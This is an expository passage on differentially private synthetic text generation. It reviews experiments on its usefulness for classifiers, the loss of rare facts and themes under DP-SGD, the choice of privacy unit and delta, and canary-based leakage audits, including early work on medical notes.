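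A more recent experiment separates the two sources of knowledge. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to predict the next word of medical abstracts from PubMed. They trained their generator, a 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5, with noisy scores for how closely its output resembled the abstracts, rather than fine-tuning it on them with DP-SGD. For comparison, they also generated text with the model before this training, when it had learned nothing from the private abstracts. The table shows the percentage of next words predicted correctly at ε = 1.

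| Training data | BERT-small | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the generator before private training | 16.9 | 33.0 |
| Text from the generator after private training | 16.8 | 36.8 |
| The real abstracts, with direct private training | 6 | 41.6 |

BERT-small did far better when trained on synthetic text than with direct private training on the real abstracts. But synthetic text generated without the real abstracts worked just as well, so the whole advantage came from the generator's public pretraining. BERT-small needed that pretraining because its own had not taught it to generate text from left to right. GPT-2, which was pretrained to do this, learned more from the real abstracts, even with clipping and noise, than from the synthetic ones. Direct private training also worked better for GPT-2 on news articles, chat logs and meeting transcripts.

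Some of the early advantage also came from weak baselines. Mattern and colleagues report that synthetic text beat direct private training by 5.5 points on IMDb at ε = 3, but they chose their settings by educated guesses. Kurakin and colleagues had more reviews and tuned their settings more carefully. At the same ε, they got 89.7% from direct private training and 90.6% from synthetic text, a lead of only 0.9 points.

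In another comparison by Yue and colleagues, training on 100,000 synthetic reviews gave a rating accuracy of 69.4%, while direct private training on 100,000 real reviews gave 66.9%. This comparison favours synthetic text because the generator had learned from all 1.9 million real reviews. Direct private training on the full set gave 70.1%.

The two routes are about equally useful for a single well-pretrained classifier. Synthetic text is more useful when the data holder needs several models or wants to try many settings before choosing one.

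Kurakin and colleagues tested whether such trials are reliable. They trained classifiers on synthetic film reviews with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then ranked the combinations by accuracy on held-out synthetic reviews and again by accuracy on real ones. For BERT trained on text from a LoRA-tuned model at ε = 1, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.96 when they trained on real reviews and used held-out real reviews for the first ranking.

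The rankings agreed less well on the best settings, but this mattered little here because all the settings in the top quarter led to about 90% accuracy. The accuracies match those of classifiers trained on synthetic text, so the experiment seems to show that synthetic reviews can guide the tuning of a classifier trained on synthetic text. Finding the best settings for later training on the real reviews would require a different test.

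### Loss from generating and loss from privacy

Even without DP, synthetic text is usually a little worse than real text for training a classifier. On Yelp star ratings, the classifier lost 2.4 points when trained on synthetic text instead of real text, and a further 1.5 when the text was generated with DP. Part of the first loss may come from training on 100,000 reviews instead of 1.9 million. The loss from using synthetic text was also larger than the loss from adding DP in every other row of the first table except AGNews, where the losses were 1.9 and 2.4 points respectively.

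Better generators reduce both losses. With the smallest GPT-2, Yue and colleagues measured a loss of 4.4 points from generation and 2.4 from privacy. Private text from the largest of their three generators was slightly more useful than non-private text from the smallest (69.4% against 68.9%).

The training method can matter even more. In Kurakin and colleagues' AGNews experiments, full fine-tuning without DP led to a loss of only 2.6 points, but adding DP at ε = 1 increased the loss by another 25.4 points. With LoRA, adding DP increased the loss by less than a tenth as much.

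Yue and colleagues also tested their method on data that was actually private, a million pieces of customer feedback on Microsoft products. The feedback might mention a job title, a company or a place, which together could identify the customer. They fine-tuned their largest GPT-2 at ε = 4 and trained classifiers to predict three attributes. They do not name the attributes, but give product names and satisfaction scores as examples of such attributes.

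| Attribute | Real feedback | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 5 classes | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.642 |
| Second, 45 classes | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.536 |
| Third, 5 classes | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.552 |

The results for the two attributes with five classes resemble those on Yelp. The attribute with 45 classes lost 18 points, almost 16 of them even without DP. Yue and colleagues blame the number of classes and the size of the collection, which is about half that of the Yelp data. Removing the privacy protection entirely would have recovered only about two points, so a larger ε would have helped little. Microsoft would probably have gained more from a stronger generator or from more feedback in the small classes.

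DP can reduce the usefulness of synthetic text much more when there is less real text to learn from. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to assign book summaries to 227 genres. A classifier trained on real summaries was right 47% of the time. Classifiers trained on synthetic summaries from three of the models were right 31% to 40% of the time without DP, and 9% or 10% of the time at ε = 1.

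Differential privacy lowered accuracy by 22 to 30 points on the book summaries. The training set had only 10,000 summaries, an average of about 44 per genre. The summaries almost never state their genre, so the generator has to learn from the private records what makes a plot a mystery or a romance. In another collection, where more than 95% of the records stated the label, accuracy fell by at most four points at ε = 1.

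The training settings probably made the loss larger than necessary. DP-SGD needs large batches, but Çano and Habernal used batches of only 8 or 16 records, while Kurakin and colleagues used at least 1,024. Çano and Habernal's experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning settings work badly with DP, but weaker evidence of how well private training can do on this task.

### Short texts, small classes and rare subjects

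Classification accuracy can miss changes in the text itself. One of the most consistent changes is that private text is shorter. Reviews from Yue and colleagues' largest generator averaged 89.4 tokens without DP and 84.5 with it, and the drop was larger for smaller generators. Synthetic customer feedback was also shorter with DP.

Çano and Habernal found much larger reductions in length at ε = 1. Real book summaries in their collection average 495 tokens. The three models' summaries averaged 410 to 516 tokens without DP, but only 164 to 196 with it. Posts from online mental health forums fell from about 150 tokens to between 62 and 84. Çano and Habernal report that private texts were at least 77% shorter, but they misread a ratio. The smallest reduction was 43%, from an average of 145 tokens to 82.

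The shorter texts also had more grammatical errors and more repetition. In the book summaries, the ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs fell from about 0.44 to between 0.31 and 0.34, even though a short text has less room to repeat itself.

The shortening may occur because every training record ends with the same end marker. The gradients for this marker point in similar directions, so they add up across the batch. The content that continues a long text, such as the next turn of a plot, differs between records, so its gradients are more easily lost in the noise.

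Synthetic text is worse for small classes for a similar reason. A class with 50,000 reviews contributes to every batch and one with 50 is absent from most, but the noise is the same in either case. Yue and colleagues observed that strict privacy damages the smallest classes most. A classifier trained on the synthetic data may therefore fail on the complaints that few customers make.

Yue and colleagues tested what happens to rare subjects by adding one to the Yelp data. They had a version of GPT-3 write reviews that mentioned beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, each in different words, and added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these reviews. They then counted how often the theme appeared in a synthetic set about the same size as the original.

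| Planted reviews | Share of real data | Found without DP | Found at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.053% | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.526% | 57,040 | 32,271 |

A theme that a thousand reviewers had mentioned almost vanished from the private text. Clipping reduces the influence of such unusual reviews by limiting the length of each review's gradient. The model gives "Van Gogh" a low probability in a restaurant review, so a review that mentions him has a large gradient. Suppose its gradient has length 10 and an ordinary review's has length 2. Without clipping, the unusual review counts five times as much as the ordinary one. A clipping limit of 1 shortens both gradients to length 1, so the two reviews count equally.

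The noise then hides much of what remains. A batch of 4,096 reviews would contain about two of the thousand that mention Van Gogh. After clipping, their gradients have a combined length of at most about 2, and part of that concerns the food and the service. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1, so it can easily outweigh the part of the gradient that teaches the model to mention Van Gogh. With 10,000 planted reviews, the batch would contain about 22, enough to stand out from the noise. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real threshold also depends on the length of training, as some of the noise cancels out over many steps.

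DP does not require such a loss. If the data holder had counted the Van Gogh reviews and added Laplace noise at ε = 4, the result would typically be off by less than one review. But the data holder would have to know in advance what to count. DP-SGD has to protect everything the model might learn from a review, and a theme found in one in 1,900 reviews accounts for very little of the training signal.

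When the theme survived, it appeared too often. The 10,000 planted reviews made up 0.5% of the real data, but the theme appeared in 1.7% of the private synthetic reviews and 3% of the non-private ones. The planted reviews may have resembled each other more than real reviews do, and the sampling settings favoured likely words. Whatever the cause, an analyst who used the private synthetic reviews to estimate how many people mention a subject could get a figure far too high or far too low. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) also reports that earlier private synthetic datasets often fail to preserve key statistical attributes of the originals.

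### Why sentiment tests flatter the method

Mattern and colleagues repeated their IMDb experiment with only 25 real reviews, and the classifier still reached 82.8% accuracy at ε = 3. A generator can learn very little from 25 reviews under DP, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from GPT-2's pretraining, as Mattern and colleagues suggest. A high score on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of how much the synthetic text has preserved from the private collection.

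Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, give three reasons why the usual tests are too easy:

- Modern language models can already judge sentiment before they see any of the private text.
- A classifier often needs only the style of a text or its general subject. It can succeed even if every name and number in the synthetic text is wrong.
- The generator is often much larger than the classifier, as with Kurakin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and BERT. A small model can improve just by learning from a large one's writing, whatever the private data contain.

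The pretraining data may even have included the test reviews, a problem that Kurakin and colleagues took steps to avoid.

Liu and colleagues designed a test without these weaknesses. They used two collections of about 200,000 records each. One describes a world of creatures called Geminon, invented for the test, and the other consists of news articles published after the models' training data ended. The test questions are short and factual, such as which type the creature Boreling is (ice) or who refereed a particular cricket match. The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 both to generate the synthetic text and as the model trained on it, so a stronger generator cannot account for any improvement.

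If a benchmark tested whether a model remembered one person's secret, better privacy protection would lower the score. Liu and colleagues therefore asked about facts that appear in many separate records, about 200 for each fact about the creatures and at least 200 for each news item. The table shows the percentage of questions the 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Training data | Geminon | News |
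|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real text | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Without DP, the synthetic text kept almost all of the real text's value for training. At ε = 10, it kept almost none, and training on the synthetic news made the model worse than no training, possibly because the generator still wrote fluent articles but filled them with the wrong names. Even ε = 100, which is far too high for a useful privacy guarantee, recovered only a small part of the loss. A lack of computing power is unlikely to be the cause, because private training used more than five times as much as ordinary training.

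MAUVE, the usual measure of similarity between real and synthetic text, fell only from 0.83 without DP to 0.73 at ε = 10 for the Geminon texts, while the share of correct answers fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. Kurakin and colleagues found that MAUVE, with a suitable embedding model, predicted very well which synthetic datasets would produce good classifiers. The two results are consistent if MAUVE mainly reflects style and subject, which are what a classifier needs. A data holder who checks synthetic text with MAUVE alone could therefore release text that resembles the real text but has most of its facts wrong.

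Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is the cause. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce large gradients, which clipping reduces the most. The poor result at ε = 100 fits this explanation, because a larger ε reduces the noise but leaves the clipping in place. Some noise remains at ε = 100, though, so the result doesn't prove the explanation. Training with clipping but no noise would test it more directly.

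Most of the loss comes from private training, not from using synthetic text. When Liu and colleagues trained the model directly on the real records with DP, it did only slightly better than with private synthetic text. So the model failed to learn most of the facts under private training, and better sampling from the generator could not have recovered them.

How well private synthetic text preserves a fact also depends on how often the fact appears in the real text. For news, training on private synthetic text began to beat no training only when about 600 articles supported the answer. A company may be able to learn from private synthetic reviews whether its customers are satisfied. But to learn which part of a product keeps breaking, it may need hundreds of customers to report the same fault before the synthetic reviews mention it reliably.

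At least one private method still produces useful text for classification when the real text is newer than the models. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) uses reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which appeared after all the tested models were released. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so small classes count as much as large ones. Real reviews scored only 34.6%, so the task is almost certainly harder than sentiment classification. Text from private evolution, which uses private votes to select a model's outputs without training the model, scored about 13%. The paper's own method, also differentially private, scored close to the real reviews.

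## How far does the privacy guarantee protect the people in the text?

The ε reported for synthetic text applies to a privacy unit, which in most studies is one document. A patient who hears that a hospital's synthetic notes have an ε of 1 may therefore mistake it for a promise about herself. Yue and colleagues protected single reviews, and Kurakin and colleagues protected sequences of 512 tokens, long enough for a typical full review. A limit on what leaks about each document also applies to each person only if each person appears in only one document and nobody writes about anyone else.

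### Ten notes about one patient

Suppose the hospital holds ten notes about the patient and protects each one at ε = 1. Let D₀ be the collection without her notes, D₁ the collection with one of them, and so on up to D₁₀. Each collection differs from the next by one note, so the definition of DP applies to every step. Chaining the ten steps gives

Pr[M(D₁₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(10ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^(9ε)).

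Under a rule called group privacy, an ε of 1 for each note becomes an ε of 10 for a patient with ten notes. An attacker's odds of being right that her notes are in the collection can then grow by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An attacker who starts out 1% sure could become 99.6% sure, compared with 2.7% for a single note. δ also grows by a factor of about 12,800, from 0.000003 to about 0.04.

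Ponomareva and colleagues point out that such conversions can be loose, so a real attacker may learn much less than the bound allows. But without a better proof, the hospital can't promise the patient a stronger guarantee than ε = 10.

The hospital could lower ε to 0.1 per note, so that ten notes add up to 1, but this requires much more noise. It could also make the patient the privacy unit, either by combining the gradients of all her notes and clipping the total once, or by using only a few notes per patient. Counting patients instead of notes leaves fewer units, and Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that DP fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands. A hundred thousand notes from 10,000 patients would barely meet that minimum. If several hospitals pooled their notes and each wanted all its patients protected as one unit, there would be far too few units.

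Choosing the unit is harder for emails and chats because they involve several people. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a method that assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients, then selects emails for training so that nobody is linked to more than a fixed number of the selected emails. The table shows what different units cover.

| Privacy unit | What the guarantee covers | What may still leak |
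|---|---|---|
| Word or sentence | A password that appears once | Anything that takes several sentences to tell |
| Document | One email or note | A fact that recurs in a person's other documents |
| Person, as author | Everything the person wrote | What others wrote to or about the person |
| Person, as author or recipient | Everything the person sent or received | What other people wrote to each other about the person |

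Bommasani and colleagues' original proposal for private synthetic text was to protect single words, the weakest of these units.

Even a guarantee for each person depends on knowing which texts belong to whom. Companies usually treat each account as one person, so someone with two accounts has an ε of 2 when the company states 1. That error is small enough to tolerate, but a larger one arises when many people write about the same secret.

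### A secret that several people mention

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob then mentions it to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in Bob's. In a real case from the emails of the energy company Enron, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work there, so a guarantee defined per employee does not include her as a separate unit of protection.

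Group privacy still gives some protection when few people know the secret. If five relatives discuss one person's illness and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the illness is protected at ε = 5. But more than 300 journalists wrote to each other about the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything. At ε = 1 per journalist, the guarantee for the whole investigation would have an ε of over 300, which is too high to give any meaningful protection.

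DP protects information less the more people share it. Brown and colleagues object that a secret isn't safe to publish just because many people know it. A company may give hundreds of employees the same credit card number, and many members of a support group may know the same secret. DP-SGD can't distinguish such secrets from harmless trends. When Yue and colleagues planted mentions of a restaurant's Van Gogh paintings in 10,000 reviews, the theme still appeared in the synthetic text after private training. A confidential project mentioned in thousands of emails might appear too.

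Yue and colleagues therefore recommend combining DP with other measures, such as deleting duplicates and blacking out personal details. These help protect card numbers and copied messages, but do little for a question like "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?", which contains no name or number and can be phrased in many ways.

Brown and colleagues conclude that DP alone can't make a language model preserve privacy, because people expect information to stay in the context where they shared it. That is a much stricter standard than DP's limit on the effect of one unit. Their argument is a good reason not to call synthetic text "private" without naming the unit. It is a weaker reason to avoid DP, since text generated without DP would leak secrets that appear in several units at least as easily, and would have no limit on leaking secrets that appear in only one.

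### When training sequences mix several texts

A data holder can choose a sensible privacy unit, such as one note, and then accidentally change it while preparing the data. Language models train on sequences of a fixed maximum length, such as 512 tokens. To avoid wasting computation on half-empty sequences, developers often pack texts, joining them end to end and cutting the result into equal pieces. DP-SGD then clips the gradient of each piece, so the stated ε applies to individual pieces and may not hold for a whole note.

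If a sequence contains short notes about four patients, removing one note replaces that sequence with a different one, which counts as removing one sequence and adding another. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each sequence therefore gives the note a weaker guarantee of ε = 2. A 2,000-token note can stretch over five sequences, filling three and sharing the other two with other notes. Taking it out removes three sequences and replaces two, which weakens its guarantee to ε = 7.

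Both sums assume that the remaining notes stay in place. If the developer's program closes the gap, every later note moves forward and most of the later sequences change. Group privacy then gives no useful limit for a single note.

The simplest solution is to give each text its own sequence and cut off any excess. Yue and colleagues did this with a limit of 128 tokens for most of their experiments. A hospital could also pack notes together only if they are about the same patient. If it used one such sequence per patient, a privacy guarantee for each sequence would also be a guarantee for each patient.

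### How much a large δ allows

Mattern and colleagues set δ to 1/(2n), where n is the number of training records. Under this rule, the worst-case procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ would expose half a record on average, whatever n is. For their 5,000 film reviews, δ is 0.0001, and this procedure would expose at least one review in 39% of runs.

The paper's smallest experiment used only 25 reviews, and the paper doesn't make clear whether n in the formula for δ is then 25 or 5,000. The formula uses the size of the training set, which has 5,000 reviews, but the paper also describes training the generator on a subset of it. If n is 5,000, δ stays at 0.0001, and the worst-case procedure would expose one of the 25 reviews in about 0.25% of runs. If n is 25, δ is 0.02, and the procedure would expose one in 40% of runs.

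DP-SGD does not publish records outright. With Gaussian noise, a large δ mainly makes ε look smaller. In a single release, noise just sufficient for ε = 3 at δ = 0.02 gives an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 0.0001 and about 6 at δ = 0.00001. Between ε = 3 and ε = 6, the limit on how far an attacker's odds can rise grows from a factor of 20 to about 400. So if δ was 0.02, the result for 25 reviews at ε = 3 had much weaker protection than that ε usually implies.

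Other common rules for choosing δ are stricter, though not always by much. Setting δ = n^(−1.1) would let the worst-case procedure expose 0.32 records on average from a collection of 100,000. Yue and colleagues used δ = 1/(n log n), which gives an average of about 0.07 records for their 1.9 million reviews. The noise needed grows slowly as δ shrinks, so a data holder can choose a far smaller δ without adding much more noise.

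### The text the model saw before

DP fine-tuning usually starts from a model pretrained without privacy protection. The guarantee compares two fine-tuning datasets and treats the pretrained model as fixed. If a review was also in the pretraining data, the guarantee still holds, but it doesn't limit what the finished model may reveal about that review from pretraining.

Kurakin and colleagues found training and test examples from the standard benchmarks in the data used to pretrain GPT-2, the model Yue and Mattern used in their early experiments. The overlap may have weakened the privacy of the training reviews. It may also have inflated the accuracy scores, because the generator had already learned from some of the test reviews.

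Kurakin and colleagues pretrained their own model on the Pile, a large public text collection, after removing every sequence of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in one of their three benchmark datasets. This also removes copies quoted on other websites, which deleting only the datasets themselves would miss. It doesn't remove paraphrases or anything shorter than 50 tokens, such as a name with a phone number.

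Hospital notes are unlikely to be on the web, so direct overlap is less of a problem for them, but the web contains other information about the same patients. Brown and colleagues stress that people do not always intend publicly available text for general use. Someone may post a stranger's address to harass them, and a software developer who lists a phone number for colleagues has not agreed to its use in a chatbot. The researchers conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly wrote for public use.

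Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini made a broader case in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). They argued that:

- Calling a model private when its pretraining data include sensitive web text misleads the public and could damage trust in DP.
- The usual benchmarks resemble the pretraining data, so they may exaggerate how much public pretraining helps with truly sensitive data, which can look very different.
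- The best pretrained models are often too large to run locally, so people may have to send their private data to an outside company to use them.

The first point is hard to dispute, but a data holder can address it by making a narrower privacy claim. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that a hospital which fine-tunes an open model needs to know how much risk the fine-tuning adds. If the model could already produce a patient's name from having seen it on the web, the hospital's notes are not the cause. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, though the patient's name can still be exposed.

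Another answer is to pretrain with DP as well. Google did this in 2025 with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model with an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that it performed roughly as well as models trained without DP about five years earlier. This is a serious drawback, because the usefulness of synthetic text depends strongly on the quality of the generator. The guarantee also has the packing problem, because Google split long documents across several sequences and combined short ones.

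The evidence is mixed on whether public pretraining helps when the private data differ from the public data. In Gong and colleagues' image benchmark, pretraining on ordinary photographs raised accuracy on microscope images of lymph-node tissue by about five points, so it can help even when the two kinds of data look quite different. For text, Liu and colleagues found that private training failed to teach a model most facts that were absent from its pretraining data. Public pretraining therefore seems to help a model write in the right form, but it can't supply information that only the private records contain.

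The third point is somewhat weaker now. Anyone can download and run many capable models, and Tan and colleagues' CTCL generator has only 140 million parameters, so a hospital with its own servers does not need to send its notes elsewhere.

### Planting secrets in restaurant reviews

A proof can't show whether the software works as intended or how much an attacker would gain in practice, so researchers also try to extract secrets. Yue and colleagues wrote five fake Yelp reviews, called canaries, each with a different kind of personal detail. One complained that the food took six hours to reach a particular street address. They added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each canary to the real reviews, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the combined set, and searched the synthetic reviews for the personal details.

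They also tested the model directly. For each detail, they made 10,000 similar alternatives, such as other addresses, and ranked the true detail among them by the probability the model assigned to each. Rank 1 means that the true detail was the most probable. The table gives the average rank of the five canaries.

| Copies of each canary | Rank without DP | Rank at ε = 4 | Leaked without DP | Leaked at ε = 4 |
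|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,017 | 3,926 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,320 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 969 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When each canary appeared 100 times in the training data, four of the five leaked into the synthetic text without DP, and none did at ε = 4. But five is a small sample. If each canary had a 45% chance of leaking, a test of five would find no leaks about one time in 20.

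Yue and colleagues conclude that the privately trained model could not distinguish the true details from the alternatives, but the average rank of 969 casts doubt on this. If the model had learned nothing and the alternatives were equally plausible, the average rank would be about 5,000, and five random ranks would average 969 or less only about once in 4,500 tries. GPT-2 may have given some of the true details a higher probability even before fine-tuning, but that would not explain why the rank fell as the number of copies rose.

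This is consistent with the guarantee. By group privacy, 100 copies at ε = 4 have a combined ε of 400, which is weak enough to allow the model to learn them completely. The model learned far less, which suggests that DP-SGD often protects repeated text better than the formal guarantee requires.

The second row shows why it matters whether outsiders can access the model or only its text. Without DP, the model ranked every true detail first after ten copies, but none of the details appeared in the synthetic reviews. An outsider with access to the model could have extracted secrets that the published text did not contain. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, early vendors of synthetic data discarded the generator after producing a dataset, while newer services often let customers query it. The DP guarantee is the same for both, but an audit of the text alone would underestimate the privacy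 risk of the newer services.

### Canaries that leave a trace

The opposite mismatch can also mislead an auditor. Meeus and colleagues found that gibberish canaries are the easiest to detect in a model but leave almost no trace in its synthetic reviews.

Meeus and colleagues solve this by beginning each canary with part of a real review and ending it with improbable text. When the model generates reviews, it sometimes produces an opening like the canary's. If it has memorised what follows, its next words shift towards the improbable ending. They generated that ending by sampling from the original model at an adjusted temperature until the whole canary was within 10% of their target perplexity. At the same overall perplexity, these mixed canaries were easier to detect than canaries made only of ordinary or only of improbable text.

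The attacker has only the synthetic text, and uses it to build a simple model of which word follows which. In the version that looks at pairs of words, the probability of word b after word a is

(C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V),

where C counts how often the pair or the single word appears in the synthetic text and V is the number of different words. The 1 prevents a pair that never appears from getting a probability of zero. If "spicy" appears 200 times, "ramen" follows it 30 times and V is 10,000, the result is 31/10,200, or about 0.3%. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives its signal.

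Common phrases get a high signal whether or not the model trained on them. The attacker therefore calculates the same signal from the output of reference models trained on similar data, and divides the original model's signal by the reference models' average. A canary with a ratio well above 1 was probably in the training data.

When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned a model without DP, their attack on the synthetic text reached an AUC of 0.77 on a collection of sentence pairs, slightly higher than on film reviews and news articles. Attacks on the model itself were much stronger. A canary, which is a record planted in the training data to test for leaks, had to appear about eight times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text alone as it was from the model. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the strongest attack on the text fell to an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

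The formal limit at ε = 8 is far weaker and, ignoring δ, allows an AUC of up to 0.9997 for a record that appears once, and even higher for a repeated canary. The empirical result is some of the best evidence that a fairly large ε can protect synthetic text in practice. It does not show that ε = 8 is safe in general, because a better attack, or one with access to the model, might succeed.

### Matches that would have happened anyway

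Amin and colleagues' 2026 audit doesn't require designing canaries, which takes expertise, or training reference models, which takes a lot of computation. The data holder randomly divides the real records into two parts, generates synthetic text from one and holds back the other. The auditor then lists details that are rare in the real data, such as one person's phone number, and searches for them in the synthetic text.

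The synthetic text will also contain some numbers from the held-back records, which the generator never used. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures. The generator may have learned the local area code and produced a real number by chance, or it may have seen the number in pretraining. On the Finance dataset, 271 of 763 matches containing personal details were phantoms. A search without a control group would have counted them as leaks, overstating the leakage by more than half.

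The same problem affects an older test by Mattern and colleagues, who looked for near-copies of training reviews in 10,000 synthetic film reviews. With 5,000 training reviews, they found 13 near-copies without DP, two at ε = 8 and one at ε = 3. They took the three matches with DP as a sign that private models still leak some training data. But they did not count near-copies of reviews left out of training, so those three matches could equally have appeared even if the model had never seen the reviews they resemble.

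A control group can also test a claimed ε. In a simplified example, suppose the two parts are the same size, and 100 rare phone numbers, each from a different person, appear in the synthetic text. If the generator learned nothing about individuals, each number is equally likely to come from either part, and 60 or more would come from the training part only about 3% of the time. A count of 60 would therefore be fairly good evidence of some leakage, but it would still be consistent with ε = 1, which allows an average of up to 73 from the training part. A count of 85 would be strong evidence against that claim, since a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time if ε were 1. The full method also handles parts of different sizes and people whose records contain several rare details.

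Amin and colleagues search for personal details, rare word sequences, and synthetic records whose meaning closely matches that of an unusual real record. The auditor can add other types, but the test detects only the types the auditor has thought to include. It also provides little information about rare worst cases, because most real records are easier to protect than a well-designed canary.

Like the attacks on the PATE-GAN programs, such an audit can show that a stated ε is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. Amin and colleagues still consider a failure to detect leakage informative if the audit finds few matches and covers the kinds of leak that worry the data holder. For a hospital, that would mean dividing the collection by patient, so that all notes about one patient fall in the same part. If the hospital divided it by note, a detail that recurs in a patient's notes could appear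 in both parts, and the control group would then contain her data.

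## Has private synthetic text worked for medical records?

Most of the evidence so far comes from reviews, news articles and other public text. A few studies have tested the method on medical text. In those studies, classifiers trained on private synthetic notes could recognise a handful of common diagnoses, but the notes were much less useful for more specific tasks. Results differ between studies on how large this drop in usefulness is and how much private information the notes leak.

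### Why clinical notes are harder than reviews

Much of this research uses MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records from Boston, and especially its discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) uses training summaries that average 3,360 tokens, whereas Yue and colleagues cut reviews off at 128 tokens in most of their experiments. DP-SGD clips every record's gradient to the same maximum size, so a long summary can't change the model any more than a short review can. A summary also has to be consistent throughout, so the drugs listed at the end must fit the diagnosis at the start.

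Many conditions are rare. MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, contains more than 5,000 International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which hospitals use to label stays. Most of these codes will have the same problem as the smallest classes in the Yelp data. Some collections are also tiny. One standard test set has 620 discharge summaries, while DP fine-tuning usually needs tens of thousands of records.

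Exact facts matter more in medical records than in reviews. A private generator should not learn that one patient took a certain drug, but it needs to learn what the drug is for. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a fact may have to appear in hundreds of records before a model learns it through private training, unless the model already learned it in pretraining.

Finally, a per-note privacy guarantee is weaker for the patient as a whole, because patients have many notes. MIMIC-III holds more than 2 million notes on about 40,000 patients, or roughly 50 each. If a hospital trained on all the notes at ε = 1 per note, group privacy would guarantee the average patient only ε = 50. Discharge summaries are less of a problem because patients have fewer of them, with nearly 60,000 hospital stays for 38,645 adults.

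### Why removing names is not enough

US law lists 18 types of identifying detail, such as names, dates and contact details, that must be removed before a medical note counts as de-identified. People miss some of these details. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (Melamud and Shivade, 2019) cites a test in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for them and individually found between 63% and 94%.

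Even perfect removal of identifiers would leave the patient's medical history. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the notes in a large part of MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the database, contained at least one medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as the clinical course and the medication list, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms. A neighbour who knows about someone's operation and two of their drugs may be able to find that person's note and read the rest of it.

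Membership inference is therefore easy against de-identified notes. An attacker who knows enough facts about a patient can search the notes for those facts, without needing word statistics or reference models. MIMIC's managers evidently take the risk seriously, since they require researchers to complete training and accept strict terms before using the de-identified records.

### Measuring privacy without guaranteeing it

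Melamud and Shivade trained LSTMs, a type of language model common before today's transformers, on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Their larger training set had 59,396 summaries and 104 million words. They did not use differential privacy. Instead, they measured how much a single note changed the model's predictions. For a note c with words w₁, w₂ and so on, their score is

max_i |log p_T(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) − log p_{T∖c}(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)|,

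where p_T is the probability from a model trained on all the notes and p_{T∖c} the probability from one trained without c. Suppose the next word in a note is "sarcoidosis", a rare disease. If the full model gives it a probability of 0.05 and the other model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 50 and the score is at least ln 50, or 3.9.

The score looks like an ε, since both are logarithms of a probability ratio, but it guarantees much less. Each score requires training another model, so Melamud and Shivade tested a sample of 30 notes and averaged the results. If 29 notes scored 1 and the last scored 10, the average would be only 1.3. The score also measures only the most affected word in a note. If a hundred words each became 10% more likely, the whole note would become almost 14,000 times as likely, but the score would be only 0.1.

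Researchers tested the usefulness of the synthetic notes by training models on them for three tasks: judging how closely medical words are related, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and restoring capital letters. On some of these tasks, the synthetic notes were nearly as useful as real ones. However, a note could have the wrong drug for the diagnosis and still help with all three.

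In *Differentially private medical texts generation using generative neural networks* (2021), Al Aziz, Ahmed and colleagues applied differential privacy to medical text. Wu and colleagues describe the texts as relatively short clinical passages. Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues object in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) that the 2021 study did not test for leakage and that its measures of usefulness missed errors in fluency and consistency.

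### Three diagnoses or ten

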